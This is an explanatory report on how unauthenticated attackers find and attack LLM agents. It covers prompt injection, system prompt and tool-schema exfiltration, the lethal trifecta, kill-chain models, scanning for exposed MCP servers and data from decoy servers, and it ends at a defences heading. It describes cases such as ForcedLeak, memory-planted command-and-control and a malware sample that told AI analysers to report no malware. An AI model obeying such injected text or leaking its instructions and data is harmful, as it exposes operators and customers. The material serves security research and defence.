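# Multi-stage attacks on LLM agents, from reconnaissance through unauthenticated prompt exfiltration

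## How LLM agents work and what an attacker without a login can reach

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a sequence of words and produces a likely continuation. An LLM agent is a program that lets such a model decide which software functions to call to carry out a task. Companies use agents to answer customers, sort email, write code and query databases. Because an agent acts on text it reads from many sources, people can attack it with text, sometimes without an account on the system. Security specialists call attackers unauthenticated if they have not proved an identity to the target with a login or a key. These attackers find the agent, learn which functions it can call, write text that changes its behaviour and collect what it returns, which may be its private instructions or a company's customer records. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026)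 divides attacks that begin with such text into seven stages.

### The parts of an agent

A web shop might put a support agent on its site. The shop, as operator, writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the program places in the model's input before anything the customer types. The prompt might tell the model to be polite, discuss only orders and offer small refunds without asking. The shop also gives the agent tools, which are functions it can call to look up an order, search customer records or send email. For each tool, a developer writes a schema, a machine-readable description that gives the tool's name, its purpose in plain language and its parameters. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools* includes a sample schema for a weather tool that needs a location and accepts a temperature unit.

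All of this reaches the model as one text. Anthropic's interface builds one system prompt from the tool schemas, the tool settings and the operator's instructions, so the shop's rule about other customers' privacy may be a few lines from the description of the customer search tool. The conversation comes after the system prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a similar order for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The system message, tool definitions and developer's instructions come first, then the input, whose items carry roles that signal how much weight each should have. Software converts the whole text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words and pieces of words, and the model continues the sequence.

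The model outputs either a final answer or a request for a tool call. It does not run tools itself. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, the operator's code (or, for a few tools, Anthropic's servers) performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. For example, when a customer asks about a parcel, the model outputs a request for the order tool with an order number. The shop's program queries the database, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model outputs an answer instead of a request. Bolin explains that each new user message is sent with the earlier messages and tool calls.

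The shop's code runs every tool call with permissions the shop granted in advance, so the database receives each query under the agent's credentials, no matter who typed the question. But the model receives only a tool's schema and results, not the code behind it, so an attacker who controls the model's text still cannot rewrite a check in that code.

Many agents get their tools from other organisations' software, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol's three roles. The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. A client inside the host manages connections to MCP servers, which offer tools and data for the client to discover and use.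 A local server runs on the user's machine as a subprocess of the host. A remote server accepts requests at a network address, called an endpoint, so it needs the same protection as any other web application.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an untrusted source makes the model do something its operator did not intend. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed value to the database separately, so the database engine never treats the value as a command.

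David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models do not separate instructions from data, because they process all input the same way, to predict the next token. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should plan for the risk that remains. The article calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

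Prompt injection takes two forms, which Brodt and colleagues distinguish by who the user is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions to the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that the agent reads while working for that user. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides text in a CV telling the model a recruiter uses to score CVs to approve the application. Willison would reserve the term "prompt injection" for cases that mix trusted and untrusted text, and calls it jailbreaking when users trick a model directly. The distinction matters because developers who think prompt injection only means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing tend to ignore it.

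Developers enclose each part of the sequence in role tags, special markers that identify it as the operator's, the user's, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output, and they train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models go by these tags. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recover the role that the model assigns to each token. The training material was identical web text inside different tags, so the probes could not learn to rely on style. The researchers then ran a short conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model. With the correct tags in place, the probes gave the model's reasoning passages an 85% average probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with all tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation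 tagged as the user's, so the wording affected the model's role assignments more than the tags did.

Attacks succeeded more often when the probes measured more of that confusion. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents send data out, the success rate was 2% where measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have another cause, but Ye and colleagues also ran a more direct test. When they reworded text that imitated a model's reasoning, removing the characteristic style but keeping the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%.

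Some current products resist attacks far better than these figures suggest. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs tried 72 indirect injection scenarios on the July 2026 versions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode, a Claude Code setting that screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he described an attack through a malicious software package that he doubted auto mode could stop. The zero successes were for Claude models with auto mode on, so a shop that connects a model to its own tools cannot assume the same protection.

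The frequency of such attacks is harder to establish. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) publishes a list of the ten main risks to LLM applications and checked this year's expert rankings against thousands of real incidents. Prompt injection came first for the third time, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP observed that incident counts alone would leave it out of the top ten. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because teams defend hard against injection. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried.

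### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorization determines what that user may do. When a customer logs in to the web shop, the shop has authenticated them but must still check whether they may see order 1042. If the order tool accepts any order number and queries the database with the agent's credentials, the only safeguard against a logged-in customer looking up a neighbour's order is an instruction in the system prompt.

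OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises against relying on that sentence and recommends putting permission checks outside the model, in code that gives the same result every time and leaves a record. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Agents also complicate authentication, because a service may need to identify both the agent calling it and the person that agent serves. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute, includes questions about what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should last longer than a single task.

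An attacker without a login can reach an LLM agent from three positions. One is that of an anonymous user of a public chatbot, who types into the same box as everyone else. Brodt and colleagues point out that direct injection requires only access to the input, not special privileges. In January 2024, the delivery firm DPD switched off its AI support bot after customers found that it would swear on command. The incident did little harm, but a bot that followed instructions as readily and could search customer records could have exposed private data.

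An attacker without a login can bypass both the chat window and the model by sending requests directly to a tool server. If the server doesn't require credentials, it runs the tool, so the attacker doesn't need prompt injection. Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of the 7,973 live remote MCP servers they identified offered tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a system its owner meant for internal use.

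An anonymous attacker can reach an agent without contacting it directly, by submitting a public form or sending an email and waiting for someone inside the organisation to have an agent read it. Willison describes ForcedLeak, a flaw of this kind that Noma Security reported in Salesforce's Agentforce in 2025. The researchers submitted text through a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the text led the agent to send sales contacts' details to a server the researchers controlled. A stricter login page would not have prevented this, because the employee was logged in and entitled to the data. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw.

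### The lethal trifecta at a support desk

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an outbound channel that could carry the private data. An agent with all three can leak that data to an attacker.

Suppose the web shop's staff also use the agent to work through their ticket queue. A stranger submits a ticket that contains instructions for the agent. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, the stranger's text becomes part of the model's input. The model proposes a search of the customer records, and the code runs it because the agent has that permission. The model then proposes a reply to the stranger that includes the records, and the email tool sends it. The shop had approved each tool for ordinary use, and all of them worked as designed.

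To break the chain, the shop has to remove one of the three capabilities. It can hardly stop reading strangers' messages, since that is a support desk's job. It can limit the agent's access to private data, for instance by having the code return only the orders of the person who opened the ticket. It can also restrict the agent's ability to send data out by holding every reply until an employee has read it, although a link or an image in the agent's answer can leak data too. Willison thinks this last capability is generally the easiest of the three to restrict. OpenAI restricted it with Lockdown Mode, which began reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. Lockdown Mode limits outbound network requests but does not stop injected text from distorting an answer.

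MCP makes it easy to assemble the trifecta by accident because it encourages users to combine tools from different sources. Sometimes a single source provides all three parts. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it had read.

The shop's public chatbot is different because the attacker is the user. The reply on the screen is an outward path, which the shop cannot close without switching the bot off. What the attacker can reach then depends on what the tools return to someone who has not logged in. The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent with no outward path can still follow instructions in a stranger's text to issue a refund or delete a record. OWASP classes this risk as excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third on its 2026 list.

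### What there is to take

The system prompt and tool schemas are the most exposed because they are already in the model's input when the attacker's text arrives. The model can repeat them in an ordinary reply without calling a tool, so the code that checks permissions never runs. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 list has a category called hidden context exposure, which covers system prompts, developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information. OWASP tells developers to assume that outsiders could discover all of it. An attacker who reads the system prompt learns which rules to get around. For example, OWASP's 2025 entry describes a bank chatbot whose instructions state a daily transaction limit. Tool schemas list the available functions and their arguments, which helps the attacker decide what to ask for next.

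A leaked prompt can expose infrastructure details, such as the type of database, internal addresses, passwords and access keys, if a developer has written them into it. Knowing the database product helps an attacker choose a suitable SQL injection. A working password is worse, because the attacker can use it without going through the agent again. OWASP therefore considers the real risk to be secrets stored in the wrong place and permission checks left to the model, and treats the leaked wording itself as secondary. It adds that a patient attacker can infer many of the prompt's rules by watching how the system answers.

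Customer and company data normally enter the model's input only when ordinary code runs a tool call, which it can refuse. Once the data are in the input, that check no longer protects them. Results from earlier calls stay in the conversation, and some products carry over memories from previous conversations. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used a web page to extract a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memories, through a gap in the rules on which links the chat application could open. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

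## The stages of an attack and the order they come in

In August 2026 the security researcher Veli Oguzcan Akdag presented a poster at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, about an attack on a live support chatbot. The work was part of a bug bounty, in which a company lets outsiders look for flaws in its systems and rewards them for reporting any they find. *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration* (Akdag, 2026) describes how an attacker with a browser and no login could extract the chatbot's complete system prompt, its tool schemas and a "full infrastructure fingerprint", which presumably means details of the software and servers behind it. The attack required no catalogued software flaw, exploit code or special tools. Akdag divides it into five stages and blames a different design failure for each.

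AI Village's *Poster Archive* (2026) contains only the poster's abstract, which does not name the five stages, the company or the product, so outsiders cannot check the result or tell whether the company has fixed the flaws. The abstract does not list customer records among what the attacker could obtain.

Akdag's main point is that design decisions compound. In the web shop, an error message that names the database product and a chatbot that lists its tools to anyone who asks would each be a small fault on its own. An attacker who has both pieces of information can ask for a particular tool and write its arguments to suit that database.

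### The original kill chain

Security teams described attacks in stages long before LLM agents existed. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from the US military, whose targeting doctrine has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The doctrine describes a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. The three worked for the defence company Lockheed Martin, which faced intruders who spent years trying to steal from the same organisations. They divided such an intrusion into seven phases:

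1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches the target, for instance by collecting names from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the intruder sends it, often as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually through a software flaw.
5. Installation: the code puts a backdoor on the victim's machine.
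6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts the intruder's server, which gives the intruder direct access.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came for, usually copying data out.

Defenders use the phases to find gaps in their defenses. Hutchins and colleagues drew up a table with a row for each phase and columns for ways to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy an attack. At the exploitation phase, for example, monitoring software can detect the malicious code, a patch can deny it the flaw it relies on, and memory protection can disrupt it as it runs. The phases also guide investigations. Analysts who find a backdoor know that the intruder has completed four earlier phases, and they can look for traces of each.

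Lockheed Martin's analysts used this method in March 2009. On 3 March they detected an email to five people about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had not yet patched. The harmless document inside was an exact copy of one on a professional association's website, which revealed part of the attacker's research. A similar email arrived the next day. A third, on 23 March, had a new sender, a new subject and a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders. Software that looked only for known exploits would have missed it. But the attacker had reused the same backdoor and an internet address from the 4 March email, and the defenders stopped the attack at delivery.

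Hutchins and colleagues concluded that blocking an attack at any phase defeats it, and that intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders. This holds only if the intruder has to complete every phase, which attacks on agents often don't require.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues adapted the idea to attacks that enter as text. They define promptware as prompts that exploit an application's LLM to carry out malicious activity, as malware would. Their chain also has seven stages, but only some match Lockheed Martin's.

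An attack begins with initial access, when the attacker's text enters the model's input, for example in a ticket sent to a web shop. Privilege escalation comes next. "Privilege" here means the model's willingness to do things that its training or the operator's instructions forbid, rather than control of an administrator account. Attackers raise it by jailbreaking, for instance by asking the model to play a character who is exempt from the rules. Reconnaissance follows, in which the injected text gets the model to find out which files, tools and connected services it can reach.

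Persistence means that the text survives to enter the model's input again. A poisoned email returns only when a search retrieves it. Text in an assistant's long-term memory is more dangerous because the application loads it into every conversation. Persistence makes command and control possible, in which the application keeps fetching new instructions from the internet, so the attacker can change the goal after entry. In October 2024 the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this by planting in ChatGPT's memory an instruction to check GitHub issues for commands.

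In lateral movement, the attack spreads to other users, agents or applications. In one demonstration, researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming meetings, Google Assistant opened Zoom and streamed video of the user. The chain ends with actions on objective, such as theft, fraudulent payments or running the attacker's code.

### What the incident counts measure

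Brodt and colleagues applied these stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 13 | 9 |

None of the three cases from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in the last period, for a total of 22. The paper's abstract gives the total as "at least twenty-one" and its introduction as "at least fifteen", which is the figure for the last period alone. These discrepancies don't affect the trend toward more stages. No case had more than five.

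The counts are a poor measure of how often criminals mount such attacks, since Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases and most were researchers' demonstrations. Some of the growth also comes from changes in the applications. In nine of the 22 longer chains, the persistence stage is a poisoned item left where the application could retrieve it later, such as a mailbox or shared document. If the agent searches the mailbox, an attacker who sends one email completes this stage with no further work. If this kind of persistence were not counted, five of the nine chains would drop to three stages, leaving 17 longer chains.

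The privilege escalation stage is also open to dispute. Brodt and colleagues mark it in 33 of the 36 cases. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, separates getting a model to do something it would normally refuse from steering an agent to use permissions it already has. McHugh puts EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that exposed data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, mainly in the second category, which needs no jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues still count a privilege escalation stage for it, so the number of stages in an attack could depend on who analyzes it.

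Akdag's kind of attack is missing from the survey. Brodt and colleagues do not list a system prompt as what the attacker took in any of the 36 cases, and in most of them the attacker's text reached the model through a web page, email or document. The survey describes attacks on other people's assistants far better than attacks by an anonymous visitor to a public chatbot.

### Where reconnaissance belongs

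Lockheed Martin's chain starts with reconnaissance, and the title of Akdag's poster suggests that the chatbot attack did too. Brodt and colleagues place reconnaissance third, after entry and jailbreaking, and say that the prompt performs it instead of the attacker. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* puts it first. Its five stages are recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. For agents, it adds a loop in which a successful attacker can poison more data or replace the agent's goals.

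In NVIDIA's account, the attacker wants to learn how outside data reaches the model, which tools and software libraries the application uses, and where its safeguards are. The attacker learns much of this by trying the system and watching how it responds. NVIDIA gives the example of an application that searches a document store and adds the matching documents to the model's input. The attacker reads its public documentation and learns that the store contains valuable information behind access controls. By testing the application, the attacker finds that it also collects comments from a developer forum, that it does not filter out certain invisible characters, and that its web page may allow data to leak.

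Every later step relies on these findings. The attacker then uses them to write a forum post with hidden instructions. Once the application has collected the post, a different user asks a related question, and the search returns the post along with internal documents. The model follows the hidden instructions and encodes the documents in its answer. When the user's browser displays the answer, it sends the data to the attacker's server.

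Brodt and colleagues identify reconnaissance after entry in only one of the 36 cases in their survey, an August 2024 demonstration in which a prompt made an application's model examine its surroundings and choose the next action. The attack ended in changes to database tables. In an essay for Lawfare, Brodt and colleagues note that neither the calendar attack nor a worm that spread between email assistants demonstrated reconnaissance.

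Brodt and colleagues explain that an attacker who writes a prompt for a specific application can fix the steps in advance and skip reconnaissance. But the attacker must already know how the application works. The calendar attack, for example, depended on knowing that the assistant read the titles of invitations and could open Zoom. Finding that out is reconnaissance in Lockheed Martin's terms. The stage is rare in the survey largely because Brodt and colleagues count only what happens after entry.

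The disagreement is smaller if the two activities have separate names. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, lists Reconnaissance and Discovery separately in *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Reconnaissance means gathering information to plan future operations, while Discovery means exploring the environment around an entry point to see what the attacker can control. MITRE makes the same distinction in ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Brodt and colleagues use "reconnaissance" for something closer to Discovery.

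### Which attacks fit which order

The order depends on whether the attacker can try out the target. With a public chatbot, anyone can type a question, read the answer and adjust the next one, so reconnaissance naturally comes first. Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, asked simple questions of public chatbots on more than 170 web hosts. Questions about what a chatbot could do yielded useful information 85% of the time, and answers to 54% of questions about document search indicated that the chatbot could search documents or a knowledge base. The 85% figure is less alarming than it sounds, since a support chatbot ought to explain what it can help with, but the test shows that an attacker can begin with little effort.

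*OllamaDrama* (2026) ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an exposed server for running language models. Attackers sent it 4,148 prompts asking for information about the model or the system, including the system prompt. Only 72 were distinct, which suggests that most came from scripts.

An attacker can't directly question a particular company's internal assistant. If the assistant is a commercial product, though, the attacker may be able to subscribe to it, experiment on a private copy and then send the finished attack text to the company. Reconnaissance still comes first, but it happens on a system the attacker controls, so the victim has no record of it.

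The order that Brodt and colleagues propose suits an attacker who doesn't know which agent will read the planted instructions. Instructions on a compromised website may reach a browser assistant, a coding agent or a company's research tool, each with different functions, so they have to direct the model to find out what it can do and act on the result. Brodt and colleagues point out that this depends on the model's ability to reason about its own situation. More capable models could make the method more practical, although the survey has only one example of it up to January 2026.

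The order also affects where defenders can look for signs of an attack. NVIDIA recommends restricting access to authorized users, removing revealing details from error messages and monitoring for probing. These measures help when the attacker has to interact with the system directly. Exploration after entry happens inside the agent's session, so signs of it are more likely to appear in the tool log. If an employee asks for a summary of tickets and the agent starts by listing every file it can open, someone should investigate.

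### Why stages drop out or merge

Brodt and colleagues say attackers may skip stages, combine them or run them at the same time. McHugh, who matches the seven stages to the parts of an injected prompt, likewise says the stages are optional and need not run in order. A single prompt can serve several goals in turn, such as listing the available tools and then reading files.

One message to a public chatbot can cover most of the chain. If a visitor asks which tools the chatbot has and it replies with their schemas, the visitor has explored the system and extracted internal information in one exchange. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration* describes attackers asking an agent about its tools and reading its configuration files. MITRE's *Discover LLM System Information* notes that knowing a model's instructions can help an attacker write later prompts.

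Other attacks skip stages because the target makes them unnecessary. An open tool server has no model to jailbreak, and an agent that already has permission to search customer records may do so for an attacker without being jailbroken. Some attackers don't need to get any data back. McHugh cites a malware sample, found by Check Point Research in June 2025, that contained an instruction for any AI system analysing it to report finding no malware. The instruction failed on the models Check Point tested.

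Because of these shortcuts, blocking one stage does not always stop an attack. For example, if a web shop trains its model to resist jailbreaking, attackers can still use an open tool server. Blocking a stage stops every attack only if all of them need that stage.

### The sequence for an attacker without a login

The table shows the sequence an attacker without a login would typically follow to steal data from an agent. It omits persistence, command and control, and lateral movement because an attacker who wants one system prompt or one set of records does not need them. Akdag's five stages may divide the attack differently.

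| Stage | What the attacker gains | What the next stage needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent | Evidence that an organisation runs an agent, and an address to try | An endpoint that answers strangers |
| Reaching it without a login | Replies from a chatbot or tool server, sometimes including a tool list | A model or server that discloses details about itself |
| Extracting instructions and tool schemas | The agent's rules and the names and parameters of its tools | A tool worth misusing and a way to put text into the model's input |
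| Taking control by prompt injection | Tool calls of the attacker's choosing, with the agent's permissions | Private data within the agent's reach and an exfiltration channel, meaning a path by which data can reach the attacker |
| Carrying data out | Records, files or credentials | No further stage, though stolen credentials can start another attack |

An attacker can start partway through the sequence or skip stages. Someone who submits a poisoned enquiry form starts at prompt injection, using knowledge from an earlier look at the product. At an open tool server, an attacker can go straight from reaching the server to exfiltrating data.

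## Finding an agent through public information and scanning

To attack the web shop's agent, a stranger first has to learn that the shop runs one and where it accepts requests. Security specialists call this passive reconnaissance when the stranger uses only public records and ordinary browsing. It becomes active probing when the stranger sends the shop requests designed to find out what systems it runs and what they will answer.

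Defenders care about the difference because a server can only log requests that reach it. Searching somebody else's database leaves no trace at the shop, and opening the shop's home page leaves a log entry that looks like a customer's visit. The shop usually has no chance to notice the attacker until the probing starts.

### What a stranger can learn without probing

A website's chat window runs as code in each visitor's browser. The code needs the address it sends messages to, so anyone who knows how to inspect a web page can find that address. The code may also show which vendor supplied the chatbot, and developers sometimes leave access keys in it. The site's operator can't hide the address, but it can keep keys and internal names on its own server.

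Help pages, developer guides and vendors' case studies can show which product an organisation uses and what its agent can search. The organisation controls its own documentation, but outside developers who connect to its tools need the endpoint and the parameters. It has less control over whether a vendor names it as a customer.

Public certificate logs are a less obvious source. A website needs a certificate so that browsers can check that they have reached the genuine site. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates, and obtained a fraudulent one for Google. Two years later Google started Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which issuers record their certificates so that site owners can spot fraudulent ones quickly. Each entry includes the site's name, which often describes what the server does. Intruder, a security company, searched the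 logs for names that suggested AI services and collected just over 2 million hosts to scan. The shop can't keep a certificate out of the logs if it wants browsers to accept it, but it can choose an uninformative name or get a single certificate that covers all its subdomains without listing them.

Developers also publish tool servers in package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, and in directories of MCP servers. One directory, Smithery, lists running servers with their tool schemas. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, extracted the addresses of running servers from the description files of GitHub projects. A company can keep an internal tool out of the registries, but it has to describe a tool somewhere if it wants outsiders to use it.

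Shodan, FOFA and Censys are search engines for internet-connected machines. They contact large numbers of addresses, record the replies and let users search them, so users can read the results without probing the machines themselves. Researchers, companies and governments use Censys (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, *Censys*, 2025).

Scan results for tool servers can be detailed. According to Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, its scanner requests each MCP server's tool list and stores the tools' names and descriptions, without running any of them. Someone with access to the results can read a company's tool list without sending the company any requests. Censys had listed 12,520 services by 28 April 2026, four days after it began collecting, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Of the April services, 38.5% answered only requests that included the right hostname, so Censys could not have found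 them by scanning IP addresses alone. To stay out of such an index, an operator has to keep the server off the public internet or require a login before it lists any tools.

Criminals use these search engines too. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from the security company Pillar Security, describes a group that tried to use exposed AI servers, on average, two to eight hours after public scanning. Pillar Security recorded the activity with decoy servers. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* describes a network of hijacked machines, first seen in July 2026, whose software takes the addresses of AI services from Shodan and scans those first.

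Some agents also have a discovery file at a standard web address, which describes the agent, its abilities and its endpoint so that other software can connect to it. Attackers can read a public file too, but an operator can leave out anything that outside software doesn't need, or publish no file at all. Fetching the file sends a request to the target. A single fetch looks like normal use, but a pattern of fetches may not. CyberDesserts (2026), in *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure*, recorded a group of seven IP addresses requesting an MCP discovery file on eight ports, the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections. Some of those ports belonged to services unrelated to MCP.

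### How researchers locate tool servers

Researchers who study MCP servers start from the same public sources. Padilla points out that these servers have no central directory or predictable port, and argues that no single source covers them adequately. The study therefore combined eleven sources: certificate logs, two package registries, GitHub, the model-sharing site Hugging Face, three MCP directories and three scan search engines.

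A name in a certificate doesn't prove that a server is running, so Padilla's software tried an MCP handshake with each candidate. In this opening exchange, the client gives its protocol version and the server replies with its own version and capabilities. This step moved the search from passive work to active probing, and most candidates failed the handshake test.

| Run, July 2026 | Candidates | Confirmed MCP servers |
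|---|---|---|
| 15 July (trial with fewer sources) | No figure | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

The four runs confirmed 640 distinct servers, far fewer than Censys had listed by itself in April. One likely reason is that Padilla took no more than 500 results from each Censys query. The totals therefore don't show that eleven sources find more servers than one good scanner. The better argument for combining sources is that they miss different servers, because an address sweep misses those that need a hostname and a directory includes only those that developers submit.

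Zhou and colleagues used only FOFA and Shodan, searching for traces of the protocol such as the text of typical MCP messages. They collected 28,715 candidates, of which 7,973 (28%) completed a handshake. Padilla's best run confirmed 12%. Zhou and colleagues probably had a higher rate because the search engines had often already recorded an MCP-like reply from the candidate, whereas a link on a package's page may lead to an ordinary website. Two of the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen live servers and found one that wasn't an MCP server. Their total may be too low because they counted each combination of address and port once, even if it hosted several servers under different hostnames.

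Such lists go out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as test servers and developers' laptops, though a server that was restarting would also count as missing. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical were missing. An attacker's list of the most dangerous servers may therefore stay useful for longer than a list of all servers, although 41 is a small group.

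### What decoys record

In 2025, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, set up decoy MCP servers to test how quickly outsiders would find them. One needed no login, another needed a key, and a third imitated a developer's server with a deliberately leaked key. Scanners found every decoy within days, but GreyNoise recorded no attack specific to MCP.

Interest has grown since then, and by late January 2026 MCP reconnaissance made up 60% of the attack traffic that Pillar recorded. In *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials*, Santander Pelaez (2026) found correctly formed MCP handshakes from 49 addresses in 14 days of logs from a small web host that ran no MCP server. Santander Pelaez concluded that this was a broad, distributed scan rather than one researcher's work. Some senders may still have been harmless, since researchers send the same handshake.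 One operator can also use many addresses. In another campaign that GreyNoise recorded, attacks came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, and 99% of them carried the same software fingerprint.

GreyNoise's largest dataset comes from decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. The decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses produced 80,469 of these, or 88%, in eleven days from 28 December. Their operator tried more than 70 endpoints for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. GreyNoise thinks the operator was looking for misconfigured proxies, which are servers that pass requests to a commercial model and charge them to the owner's account.

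From 22 February to 3 June 2026, Zenity Labs ran decoys that imitated Ollama and three other products for running models or agents. About 60,000 requests, from 235 addresses, only checked whether a server was working or which version it ran. Roughly 1,000 addresses read the servers' lists of available models, about 31,000 times in all. Only 57 addresses asked the model about its identity, in 446 requests. A few sources produced much of the traffic. One sent "Hi" to each of eight models 2,619 times. Another sent about 23,000 greetings across 31 models while trying 40 access keys, including a well-known default.

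Most of this activity concerned open model servers, which attackers have reason to look for just to get free computing. It is weaker evidence of interest in a shop's support chatbot, although Cohen and Fogel include chatbots without logins or rate limits among the systems under attack.

### Why a greeting can identify a model

The most common prompt in an eleven-day campaign that GreyNoise reported was "hi", followed by a question about how many states the United States has. Such prompts can reveal which models a server lets a visitor use, because each request normally includes the name of the model that should answer. A scanner can send the same greeting with dozens of model names and see which ones return an answer instead of an error. The wording hardly matters, and GreyNoise suspects that the operator chose harmless questions to avoid setting off alerts.

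Some prompts could also help a scanner tell models apart, or tell a real model from a decoy with fixed replies. One prompt asked for today's date and the model's name. Another asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which older models often got wrong because they process pieces of words instead of letters. Not every scanner seems to check the answers. CyberDesserts recorded one that asked for a particular one-word answer and returned about every 45 minutes, although the decoy never gave that word. Its operator apparently only wanted to know that the server accepted requests and returned replies in the right format.

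Asking a model for its name is more useful behind a proxy, where the name in a request may not match the model that answers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers who entered a proxy with its default key and asked the model for its name. Knowing the provider helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, use up the owner's paid allowance or move on. Models sometimes misname themselves. An attacker who wants data can also use the name to choose injected text that has worked on that model before.

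### Telling researchers from criminals

A prompt's harmless wording is a poor guide to its sender's intent. In the campaign from 62 addresses, visitors tried to make GreyNoise's decoys contact outside servers, which could have exposed a real system. GreyNoise still thinks researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible, because the visitors confirmed their results through a service common in vulnerability research. It suspects some were pushing the limits of accepted practice, with 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise attributes the campaign of greetings and trivia to a professional attacker, because both of its addresses had a record of attempts to exploit more than 200 known flaws.

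Pillar's investigation gives that attribution some support. Cohen and Fogel trace the campaign they investigated to an online marketplace that resells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40–60%. They advise defenders to block a range of 256 addresses, and one of GreyNoise's two addresses falls within it. Unrelated customers of a hosting company can share such a range, so the overlap doesn't prove that the same people ran both operations.

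Zenity Labs acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques as attackers, but it infers a malicious campaign from the volume of requests and the reputation of their sources. Security databases had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Volume alone is weak evidence of malice. The seven addresses that produced 75.7% of the traffic in CyberDesserts's 72-hour test ran software that identified itself and kept to a schedule, which CyberDesserts thinks fits a commercial intelligence company or a research group. CyberDesserts sorted the scanners into five types and judged only one clearly malicious, a type that was looking for passwords and cloud keys and reached the AI services by accident. The 40 keys tried on Zenity's decoy are better evidence of bad intent, since someone only counting exposed servers has little reason to guess keys.

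### Defences, and the limits of secrecy

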